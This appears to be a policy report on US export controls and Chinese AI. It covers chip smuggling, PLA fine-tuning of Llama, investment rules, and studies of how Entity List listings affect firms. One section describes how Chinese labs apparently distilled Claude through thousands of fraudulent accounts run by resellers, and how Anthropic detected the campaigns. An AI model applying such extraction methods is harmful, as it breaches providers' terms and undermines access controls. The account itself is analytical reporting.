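Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). An earlier inquiry into Alice Huang had found no basis for prosecution because the chips had only passed through Singapore.

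### How many chips?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The published estimates measure different things, and some are already old:

| Source | Basis | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | Model built from reported smuggling | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 |
| Experts cited by The New York Times | Judgement | Published October 2025 | "Perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips |
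| Financial Times | Contracts, company filings and interviews | Three months in 2025 | At least $1 billion |
| C4ADS | Trade records | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million |
| Commerce and Justice departments | Criminal charges | Since January 2025 | "Billions of dollars' worth" |

The 2024 estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It predates most of the prosecutions, and its range is too wide to rely much on the median.

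C4ADS has the most concrete evidence and the smallest total. It identified individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. The trade depends on false paperwork, so this method will miss most of it.

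The prosecutors' total is very large, but it rests partly on charges that courts have not yet tested, and a few big cases probably account for most of it.

Figures for Megaspeed don't belong in the table because they describe what the company bought or agreed to buy. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts its hardware purchases since 2023 at $4.6 to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 chips. The $13.3 billion in Reuters' records is for contracts, some of which may never lead to deliveries. The records also mention both a supplier and a customer, so the total may count some hardware twice. If half of the 136,000 chips had gone to China, they would equal about half of the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, but possibly almost none did.

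### Who uses the chips in the end?

Most of these cases can be traced only as far as a trader, a freight company or a data centre. When journalists or officials name a Chinese user, they usually name a private company: Alibaba in the Thai and Megaspeed cases, DeepSeek in the claims about shell companies, and INF Tech in Indonesia. The main public evidence of resale to the PLA is Kurland's statement about the four companies in 2024, along with procurement documents in which PLA units ask for particular chips.

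Commercial buyers probably take most of the restricted chips, since a leading developer needs tens of thousands of them. Megaspeed alone spent more than eight times as much on Nvidia hardware as the total published value of the PLA's AI contracts for 2023 and 2024.

The public evidence is biased towards commercial buyers. Journalists can find a large data centre through customs records, financing and staff who talk, while a military laboratory's purchase leaves few traces outside China. Intelligence agencies may know more and have reasons not to publish it. Once a reseller has chips in China, it can supply an e-commerce company and a defence institute from the same stock, and an American indictment of the exporter won't show which of them received the chips.

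Military researchers need very few chips by comparison. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s, which is enough for two ordinary servers and about the size of two average shipments found by C4ADS. Even if smuggling fell by 90 per cent, the remaining chips could fill hundreds of orders of that size, although a private developer trying to train a leading model would notice the shortage.

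## How do AI models, research and investment cross the border?

AI models, knowledge and money can all cross the border without a shipment. A PLA laboratory, for example, can download an American model if the developer has published it. A list of named organisations does almost nothing to stop downloads, and little to stop people who open accounts under false names. It is more useful for research grants and investments, because the payer usually has to identify the recipient first.

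### Models that anyone can download

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had built on an early version of Llama, Meta's open model. Some worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and at Minzu University, which is civilian. According to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the team trained Llama further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and simulation training.

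The paper is good evidence that PLA researchers wanted to use Llama, but it doesn't show that ChatBIT performed well. The researchers reported that it beat some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of words) normally used to train models. Her comparison is a little unfair because the researchers started from a model that Meta had already trained on an enormous amount of text. A small set of examples can change how such a model answers, though it probably won't teach the model much about war.

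Chinese researchers have described other uses of Llama besides ChatBIT. Two at the state aircraft maker AVIC wrote about using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air, and another paper described using Llama for police intelligence.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But Meta had few ways to enforce its terms against someone who already had a copy. American export controls would not have helped either, because software that anyone can obtain freely is generally outside the EAR. The Beijing Institute of Technology had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but a listing covers only items under the EAR. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule excluded published models, and BIS abandoned it that May.

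A PLA unit now has little reason to want Llama, because the best downloadable models come from Chinese developers. The PLA request of May 2026 for models that could run on an internal network named four of them. Some of what the PLA asks for still builds on American work, such as DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama. But if every American company stopped publishing its models, the PLA would lose very little in the short run. It might lose more over time if Chinese developers depend on American models to improve their own, as some American companies say they do.

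### Training on the outputs of American models

A developer can improve a model by sending questions to a stronger one and training on the answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but American developers generally forbid customers to build competing models this way.

In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three private Chinese companies of distilling its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000, or roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

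Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It reported that some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation fairly credible, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and campaigns for export controls on chips.

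OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. DeepSeek had partly addressed the issue in September 2025, in material published with a paper in the journal *Nature*. Its researchers said they had not deliberately trained their V3 base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages they had collected contained some. That statement predates Anthropic's accusation and does not cover Claude.

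Other critics replied that American developers had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". It is also less clear that the extraction was illegal than some coverage suggested. The Hacker News (2026) called it illegal, but Anthropic's statement made the narrower claim that it was "illicit" and breached the company's terms of service and regional restrictions.

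It is much harder to say how much the outputs helped. Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement of the improvement. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute, because a few thousand difficult, well-chosen examples may improve a model more than a million easy ones.

Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since a company needs advanced chips to do it on a large scale. But distillation also lets a company build better models with the chips it has, which makes the controls less effective.

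A government blacklist would have added little here, because Anthropic already refused to sell Claude to anyone in China, including these three companies. They got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because huge numbers of similar requests came from coordinated accounts, and it then worked out who was behind them. A blacklist might deter resellers who know their customers, but it would not help Anthropic recognise a customer who is lying.

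Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories could pass these capabilities on to military and intelligence agencies, but it describes no case in which any of the three laboratories had done so.

### Anthropic's ownership test

Before September 2025, a Chinese company could get round Anthropic's ban on customers in China by signing up through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. That month, Anthropic extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell, such as China and Russia.

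Anthropic's policy resembles the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued the same month, but it depends on where a company's owners are based rather than whether they are on a list. A Singapore company wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese retailer therefore falls under Anthropic's policy but not the Affiliates Rule. The thresholds also differ slightly. A company exactly half owned by a listed Chinese firm is restricted under the Affiliates Rule but does not meet Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50 per cent".

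Anthropic does not distinguish between private, state-owned and military-linked companies. It argues that any company under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and could use Claude for work that helps the military. That is true of Chinese companies in general, as the National Intelligence Law shows, so the policy follows from the argument. The policy also excludes a great many businesses that have never had anything to do with the PLA. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change might cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

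The test is relatively easy to apply, because a sales team can find out where a customer's parent company is based much more easily than whether the parent sells to the PLA. But it has the usual weaknesses of an ownership threshold. A Singapore start-up owned by Chinese individuals rather than a Chinese company does not clearly fall under the 50 per cent wording, though Anthropic could still refuse it as a company under Chinese control. The test also depends on customers telling the truth, so it stops a subsidiary that signs up under its own name but not the kind of fraudulent account that Anthropic described five months later.

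Because this is a private company's policy, a refused customer can't demand the evidence or challenge the decision in court, as Hesai did over its designation on a government list. But the customer can go to another developer with looser rules. OpenAI, for example, began blocking traffic from China to its developer service in 2024, a restriction based on where the user is rather than who owns the user's employer.

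### Joint research

Export controls do not cover most academic research. The EAR excludes published papers and most results that a university intends to publish. An American professor needs a licence to send controlled equipment or unpublished controlled technology to a university on the Entity List, but usually does not need one to write an open paper with its staff.

In September 2024 the House Select Committee on China reported finding about 8,800 papers with Chinese co-authors that acknowledged funding from the US Defense Department. More than 2,000 of these had co-authors at institutions that the committee considered part of China's defence research and industrial base. The papers covered many fields besides AI.

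The figures are embarrassing for the Pentagon, whose money supported this research, but they do not measure how much the PLA gained. Anyone, including a PLA engineer, can read a published paper. Collaborators also gain things the paper does not provide, such as knowledge of failed experiments, laboratory skills and early access to results. Nobody has a good way to measure these additional gains, and some of them go to the American side too.

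The committee's report also shows that listing a university does not necessarily end its research partnerships. BIS put Tianjin University on the Entity List in December 2020. Georgia Tech continued to run a joint institute with it in Shenzhen and announced its withdrawal only in September 2024, after the committee had started asking questions.

Universities often check potential partners using ratings from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The ratings are based on factors such as an institution's defence laboratories, clearance for secret work, links to weapons makers and any record of espionage. These criteria easily identify the Seven Sons but are less reliable for ordinary universities. CSET found AI-related PLA contracts at one that the institute had rated low risk.

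A large university may have thousands of researchers and only one laboratory with a military customer, so a "low risk" rating can be right for the university on average but wrong for that laboratory. It would also be misleading to treat everyone at a university rated high risk as a weapons scientist. A professor who wants to know about a partner should look at the laboratory's funders and recent contracts, where these are public.

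McFaul and colleagues found that most of the research institutions in their data are not under American sanctions, and that this complicates checks on research funding. They want those checks to rest on evidence about particular institutions, so that harmless cooperation can continue. That would take a lot of work by people who read Chinese, and many university compliance offices don't have such staff.

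In a 2018 study for the Australian institute, Alex Joske found that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007, and that some had given cover names for their employers. For example, engineers from the PLA Rocket Force's university claimed to work at the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology". A foreign university that checked a list of military institutions would have found this name only if the list included cover names.

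Since 2024, Canada has published a narrower list of about a hundred research organisations, mostly Chinese, that it links to foreign militaries or security agencies. Researchers who hold a position at one of them or take its money cannot get federal grants for work in sensitive fields, including AI. The rule does not affect grants in other fields or ban cooperation in general. It is fairly easy to enforce against honest applicants, because they must declare their affiliations before the government pays them.

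### American investment in Chinese AI

An American investor can give a Chinese start-up advice, contacts and a better reputation as well as money. The US Treasury's outbound investment programme, in force since 2 January 2025, targets this combination by banning some investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI and requiring investors to report others. Investors cannot apply for a licence, so they have to work out for themselves which rule covers a deal.

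The current rules treat an AI company according to what it builds. The Treasury bans investment in developers of systems meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. It also bans investment in any developer that has trained a system with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological. Investors have to report a deal if the developer trained a system with more than 10²³ operations.

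DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how this works. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model) and each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the training compute that would trigger a ban on American investment. Based on V3 alone, an American fund could therefore have invested in DeepSeek as long as it reported the investment, unless it knew that DeepSeek intended the model for one of the banned uses. Yet the PLA soon began to request DeepSeek's models by name.

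Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules to carry it out, which would change most of what matters for AI:

| | Rules in force | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Ban or report, depending on use and computation | Ban for any AI system |
| Other technologies | Chips, quantum | Also supercomputing, hypersonics, biotechnology |
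| Countries | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| What makes a company Chinese | Location, or at least half Chinese-owned | Also Chinese "control or direction" |
| Effect of being listed | Bans deals that investors could otherwise just report | The same, with the 1260H list added |

The draft calls AI systems "super intelligence systems" because President Trump renamed AI by executive order in September (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Despite the name, the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots, drones and self-driving cars (Rhodium Group, 2026, *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*). Rhodium's analysts think the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single threshold to identify the advanced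 models.

The ban on AI investment would therefore treat companies under Chinese control the same whether or not they had links to the PLA. A developer of shopping software would be treated like a developer of targeting software.

The outbound investment test for Chinese control is much broader than the one in the Affiliates Rule. Current outbound rules cover companies that are at least half Chinese-owned, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that the COINS Act may add those under Chinese "direction or control". In the Treasury's draft, this includes the power to direct a company's management by contract, as in a variable interest entity. A golden share might also count if it carried strong enough rights.

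The draft also addresses companies that leave China. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and the Treasury then struggled to justify its review of an investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark Capital, according to Rhodium Group. Under the draft, a company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, wherever its official headquarters were. It would also count if a Chinese citizen could direct its management, even if all its staff had moved to Singapore.

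"Control or direction" is a vague standard, but an investor can apply it more easily than an exporter could. A venture fund normally reads a company's contracts and shareholder agreements before it buys a stake, and it can decline to invest if the founders refuse to show them. A distributor selling a few servers rarely sees these documents.

Military lists still matter for deals that the draft would not ban outright. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that an investment that would otherwise only need to be reported would be banned if the company were on the Pentagon's 1260H list. For example, an American fund could invest in a maker of ordinary, older chips and report the deal, but not if the Pentagon had listed the company or, by Rhodium Group's reading, any of its affiliates or subsidiaries. The listing would make no difference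 for an AI developer such as Alibaba, because investment in it would already be banned.

When the Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, lawyers expected that limits on American investment might follow (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Four months later, the Treasury proposed linking investment limits to the list. The proposal would carry over the list's weaknesses, such as the inclusion of some companies only because the state owns them.

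The COINS Act allows a more name-based approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, it lets the Treasury publish a database of companies that the rules cover, but does not require it to. The act also allows sanctions on certain companies with Chinese ties. A database would save investors a lot of research, but an incomplete one could mislead them if they assumed that the rules did not cover a company missing from it.

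US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts only about 100 reported investments in the programme's first 21 months. That could mean that few Americans were investing in these companies, that the bans had deterred them, or that some were not reporting their investments. In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had put $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

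A complete ban may not slow the leading Chinese developers much. DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026, with the Chinese state and Chinese companies among its backers. Smaller start-ups may miss American money and contacts more, though investors from other countries could replace some of both. Some American business groups had already raised that objection to the existing programme.

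The proposal also exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, and any investment of $50,000 or less. An American fund barred from investing in DeepSeek privately might therefore be able to buy its shares after a Shanghai listing, unless the Treasury added DeepSeek to its separate list of military-industrial companies. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue final rules by 13 March 2027, and the current rules apply until then, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

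## What has listing done to the companies listed?

Chinese companies on the Entity List have on average become much smaller than similar companies outside it, according to the most direct financial study so far. But few well-known ones have collapsed, and some have grown quickly. Economists don't agree on whether listed companies do more research or less. The listings have also cost American suppliers sales, although BIS has licensed far more trade with listed companies than the word "blacklist" suggests.

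### Why the effect is hard to measure

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied which manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges BIS put on the Entity List between 2018 and 2022. More productive companies and those with larger government subsidies were more likely to be listed. State shareholding made no significant difference. A simple comparison of listed and unlisted companies would therefore mostly compare strong companies with ordinary ones.

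Economists get round this by comparing changes, a method called "difference-in-differences":

effect = (listed companies after − before) − (similar unlisted companies after − before)

Suppose the listed companies' revenue rises from 100 to 120 while similar companies' revenue rises from 100 to 160. The listed companies have grown, but their revenue is 25 per cent lower than if they had kept pace. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the listing. Economists can check that the trends matched before the listing, but not that they would have continued to match without it.

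BIS also adds companies every year, and a company listed in 2019 is a poor benchmark for one listed in 2022. Several newer studies therefore compare each year's additions only with companies that BIS has not listed yet. For companies first listed in year g, the effect in year t is:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | listed in g] − E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | not listed by t]

Y is an outcome such as revenue, usually in logarithms, and E is an average. ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", where the treatment is a listing.

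The country-wide chip controls of October 2022 complicate this comparison further. If the unlisted companies need AI chips as much as the listed ones, the comparison removes the effect of the controls and leaves only the extra effect of the listing. If the unlisted companies need fewer AI chips, as pump makers might, some of the damage from the controls will look like damage from the listing. Studies whose data stop in 2021 or 2022 largely avoid this problem, but they miss most of the period that matters for AI.

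Listing can also affect the firms used as a benchmark. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, found that when BIS listed a company, its Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48 per cent more than market movements would predict, evidently because investors expected those suppliers to take over business from American ones. A rival that takes a customer from a listed company also distorts the comparison, because the sale the listed company loses is added to the benchmark.

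### Revenue, jobs and assets

The most direct evidence on finances comes from Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a study from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and compared listed companies with unlisted ones in the same industries. Over five years, relative to that benchmark, a listing cut:

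- revenue by 58 per cent
- cash by 51 per cent
- total assets by 36 per cent
- employment by 33 per cent

Revenue was down 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after five. The solvency ratio, which compares a company's own capital with its assets, did not change significantly. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes companies shrink but on average doesn't force them out of business.

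The second half of that conclusion is weak, because the sample nearly guarantees it. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List had enough data. To be included, a company needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so one that went bankrupt in the second year would have been left out. The economists acknowledge this, and they couldn't tell whether a company had closed or had stopped publishing accounts.

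The listed companies in the sample are also much smaller than famous cases such as Huawei. Before listing, they averaged about 640 employees and 700 million yuan in annual revenue, and Huawei's revenue is more than a thousand times larger. The five-year figure is based on companies listed before 2020, a small group from before the list's main expansion.

Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed companies had set up new ones to get round the restrictions. If a company moves its orders to an unlisted sister company, its revenue collapses in the data, but its owners may be no worse off. Some of the 82 per cent fall could come from orders being moved in this way. Probably not all of it does, since employment also fell a great deal, but staff can move to a sister company too.

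Revenue falls sharply after a listing, even though a listing restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell. The study suggests that products may get worse without American parts, that customers may avoid a listed company, or that the company may be unable to fill its orders. The accounts don't show which of these matters most. Revenue fell faster in electronics and computers than in other industries, which fits a shortage of parts. Electronics companies' costs also rose.

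Hayakawa and Yang found much milder effects among companies on the mainland stock exchanges. Total assets fell by about 6 per cent in the year of listing, but that result disappeared when they used a different estimator. Total income didn't change significantly. Differences between the samples explain at least part of the gap. Stock-exchange companies tend to be larger, and Hayakawa and Yang counted every exchange-traded member of a listed group as listed, including separate subsidiaries that could still buy American goods. They also looked only at the first year or two.

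They also found that government subsidies to listed companies rose by around 23 per cent in the year of listing and then fell back. Companies facing a presumption of denial got more subsidies. Companies whose licence applications BIS reviews case by case built up their inventories instead, probably because they could still buy American goods and feared losing access to them.

### Do listed companies do more research?

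The studies of research and patents seem to contradict each other:

- Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research intensity, which is research spending relative to a company's size, rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after listing.
- Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending or research intensity.
- Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study, found that patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent, or 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality.
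- *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) reports that patent applications rose by about 28 per cent while their quality fell.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and patenting by 41.3 per cent.

The last result measures the effect of the 2007 rule on military end uses, which restricted certain goods for buyers across China without listing specific companies. It is a poor guide to the effect of a listing, because a company has a clear problem to solve when it loses access to one type of component but may have too many problems at once when it loses access to nearly everything American.

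Studies disagree about research spending partly because they measure different outcomes. A company that spends 10 yuan on research for every 100 yuan of assets has a research intensity of 10 per cent. If its assets shrink to 94 yuan and it spends the same amount, its research intensity rises to 10.6 per cent with no extra research. Hayakawa and Yang think shrinking assets explain the increases that others found, but this effect can't explain all of a 16.58 per cent rise. Selection probably matters too, because Hu and colleagues did not adjust for BIS picking unusually strong companies, which might have raised their research spending anyway.

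The patent studies cover different patents and different years. Cao and colleagues used a worldwide patent database to study companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* covers applications in China by manufacturers on the mainland exchanges up to 2023, so it includes the large additions to the list from 2020 onward. By then Beijing was pushing hard for technological self-reliance, and Chinese companies have long filed patents partly to please officials or collect subsidies. Pressure on listed companies to look inventive could explain a rise in Chinese filings alongside a fall in quality.

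*Trading Quality for Quantity?* measures patent quality by the share of applications that the patent office grants within 18 months. That share fell by almost 4 percentage points from an average of about 9 per cent, a large drop. But officials also fast-track patents in industries they favour, so the measure partly reflects government policy.

Cao and colleagues offer the more convincing mechanism. The whole decline in patenting came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After listing, companies had fewer American co-inventors per patent and more from richer Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. Patenting fell less at companies with the largest stocks of patents. This suggests that listing damages research mainly by cutting off access to people and knowledge, at least for companies that depended on them, and that the strongest companies can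 best manage without that access.

Only a few results separate state-owned from private companies. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* found that both types increased their patent applications by similar amounts, but that quality fell mainly at state-owned enterprises. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that innovation also increased among the listed companies' Chinese suppliers and competitors, with state-owned enterprises leading the increase. State-owned enterprises may respond faster when Beijing calls for domestic substitutes, and some of what they produce is low-quality filler.

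These results are about patents. Albertson and colleagues don't split their figures by ownership, and there seems to be no good estimate of whether a listing costs a private company more revenue than a state-owned one. This is a large gap in the evidence for anyone who wants to aim controls at one type of company.

### The cost to American suppliers

A listing also hurts the companies that used to sell to the listed firm. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, matched Chinese companies on BIS's lists with their American suppliers. It covered the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the milder Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods BIS could not check.

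When BIS listed a Chinese company, shares in that company's American suppliers fell by 2.5 per cent more over the next 20 days than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. The total is a one-off fall in what investors thought the suppliers were worth, not lost sales.

Suppliers' finances also worsened. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and employment by 6.6 per cent compared with similar American exporters to China, and banks charged them more for loans. Their investment in plant and equipment didn't fall significantly.

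Suppliers also became more cautious towards Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with such customers and started far fewer new ones with Chinese companies of any kind. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings or that an unlisted customer would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, suppliers didn't find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up the difference.

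The listed Chinese companies adjusted faster. They dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Suppliers in other countries gained sales too. Chinese chipmakers, for instance, bought more machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those exports. The number of suppliers doesn't show whether the Chinese replacements were worse or more expensive.

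*Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) compared 39 American suppliers of Huawei with 506 competitors that had never supplied it, from 2015 to 2023, and found that the sanctions had no significant overall effect on the suppliers' profitability. Neither the suppliers that stopped selling to Huawei nor those that continued did worse than their competitors. Those that stopped did no worse mainly because they were the ones with plenty of other customers.

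Twelve American companies began supplying Huawei for the first time after the restrictions tightened in 2020. The ten with usable accounts later had a return on assets 4 to 5 percentage points higher than their competitors'. The Huawei business may not have caused the higher returns, since companies presumably took on the legal risk only if they expected a very good deal.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Crosignani and colleagues study the suppliers of many listed customers and look at share prices, revenue and operating profit in the three years after a listing. Bai and Li study the return on assets of 39 suppliers to one customer, a group so small that a moderate loss could easily go undetected. Crosignani and colleagues' results may also be biased towards larger losses, because their main analysis of suppliers' accounts leaves out some companies whose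 shares barely reacted to the first listing. They say that including these companies gives similar but noisier results. Suppliers probably do lose revenue, but it is uncertain whether they lose profit in the long run.

The losses also spread to ordinary investors. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that American mutual funds that held suppliers' shares had lower returns and more volatility.

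### How much trade BIS still licensed

After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, it repeatedly issued temporary general licences that allowed broad classes of sales to continue. Bai and Li think the listing had little practical effect on suppliers until the second half of 2020, when the general licence lapsed and BIS extended the restrictions to more foreign-made chips.

Individual licences then allowed a good deal of trade to continue. Figures released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021 BIS approved 113 licences worth about $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth about $42 billion for sales to the chipmaker SMIC. It approved 69 per cent of the applications for Huawei and more than 90 per cent of those for SMIC. In the first quarter of 2022 it approved licences worth more than $23 billion for listed Chinese companies.

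These amounts are ceilings, and they are a poor guide to what suppliers shipped. A licence usually lasts four years, and exporters tend to ask for more than they expect to sell. Huawei said it spent about $11 billion with American suppliers in 2018, the last full year before its listing, so $61 billion would have covered more than five years of purchases at that rate.

The licences also covered only some goods. Qualcomm could sell chips to Huawei for 4G phones but not for 5G ones, and Intel could sell it laptop processors. BIS revoked some of these licences in May 2024, including Intel's and Qualcomm's. By then Huawei had had four years to prepare, which must have made the loss easier to absorb.

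No comparable figures are public for SenseTime, iFlytek or Zhipu. American law treats licence applications as confidential, so the public learns about them mainly when Congress or a supplier discloses them. This makes the econometric results hard to interpret, because when a listed company did well, outsiders usually can't tell whether it managed without American goods or kept buying them under licence.

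### Four companies

These figures come from the companies' annual reports and Zhipu's prospectus:

| | Huawei | SenseTime | iFlytek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the Entity List | May 2019 | October 2019 | October 2019 | January 2025 |
| Revenue around listing | 859bn yuan (2019) | 3.0bn yuan (2019) | 10.1bn yuan (2019) | 0.31bn yuan (2024) |
| Later revenue | 862bn yuan (2024) | 3.8bn yuan (2024) | 23.3bn yuan (2024) | 0.19bn yuan (first half of 2025) |

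#### Huawei

Huawei suffered the clearest loss. Its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, and revenue from phones and other consumer products halved, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion. Part of the fall came from the sale of the Honor brand. Huawei had also lost access to TSMC's factories and to Google's apps, and its phones were hard to sell outside China without those apps.

Huawei's revenue was back at its 2019 level by 2024, but the company had been growing fast before the listing. If it had grown by even 5 per cent a year from 2019, its 2024 revenue would have been about 1,096 billion yuan, 27 per cent more than it actually was.

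Huawei replaced what it had lost with its own operating system, phone chips made by SMIC and new business in cars and cloud computing. This was expensive, and research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, by Hayakawa and Yang's figures, and to about 180 billion in 2024, a fifth of revenue. The listing doesn't explain all of the increase, because spending had already been climbing steeply, from 59.6 billion in 2015. Some of Huawei's AI processors also contained dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo, so some of the technology that replaced American products wasn't Chinese.

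Huawei reported about 6.5 billion yuan of government grants in 2022, equal to roughly 4 per cent of its research spending. But its accounts probably leave out most of its state support. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state funding to build chip plants, some of them under other companies' names. If that is even roughly right, the state has paid for much of the chipmaking capacity that replaced TSMC's.

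#### SenseTime

SenseTime became known for facial recognition, and BIS listed it over surveillance in Xinjiang. Its revenue kept growing until 2021, when it reached 4.7 billion yuan, then fell to 3.4 billion by 2023. The drop came mainly from its "smart city" business, which sells camera software to local governments. Those governments were short of money during the pandemic and the property slump. This explains the drop better than the listing does, because revenue only began to fall three years after the listing.

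The listing was also narrow. SenseTime interpreted it as covering only the group's Beijing subsidiary, and the Financial Times reported in 2023 that the company had bought restricted components through other subsidiaries.

A separate Treasury list did more visible harm. In December 2021 the Treasury used it to bar Americans from buying SenseTime's shares, days before the company was due to sell them in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. State-backed Chinese funds were among the main buyers.

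SenseTime has since moved into generative AI and computing services, which brought in 2.4 billion yuan in 2024, nearly two-thirds of its revenue. It lost 4.3 billion yuan that year, but it was also losing money before the listing, so the losses are poor evidence of the listing's effect.

#### iFlytek

By revenue, iFlytek is the best example of a company that has comfortably survived being listed. Its sales more than doubled in five years. Most of its customers are Chinese schools, hospitals, businesses and government offices, which have no particular reason to care whether the US has listed it. Its largest shareholder is the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, which holds about a tenth of the shares.

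iFlytek's profit looks much worse. It fell from 1.56 billion yuan in 2021 to 560 million in 2022, and was 560 million again in 2024. Without one-off items, which include many government grants, the 2024 profit was 188 million.

iFlytek's profits fell three years after it was listed, which suggests that the country-wide controls and the cost of building large language models contributed more than the listing did. Until then, iFlytek could apparently still use good chips. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that it had been renting access to Nvidia's A100s.

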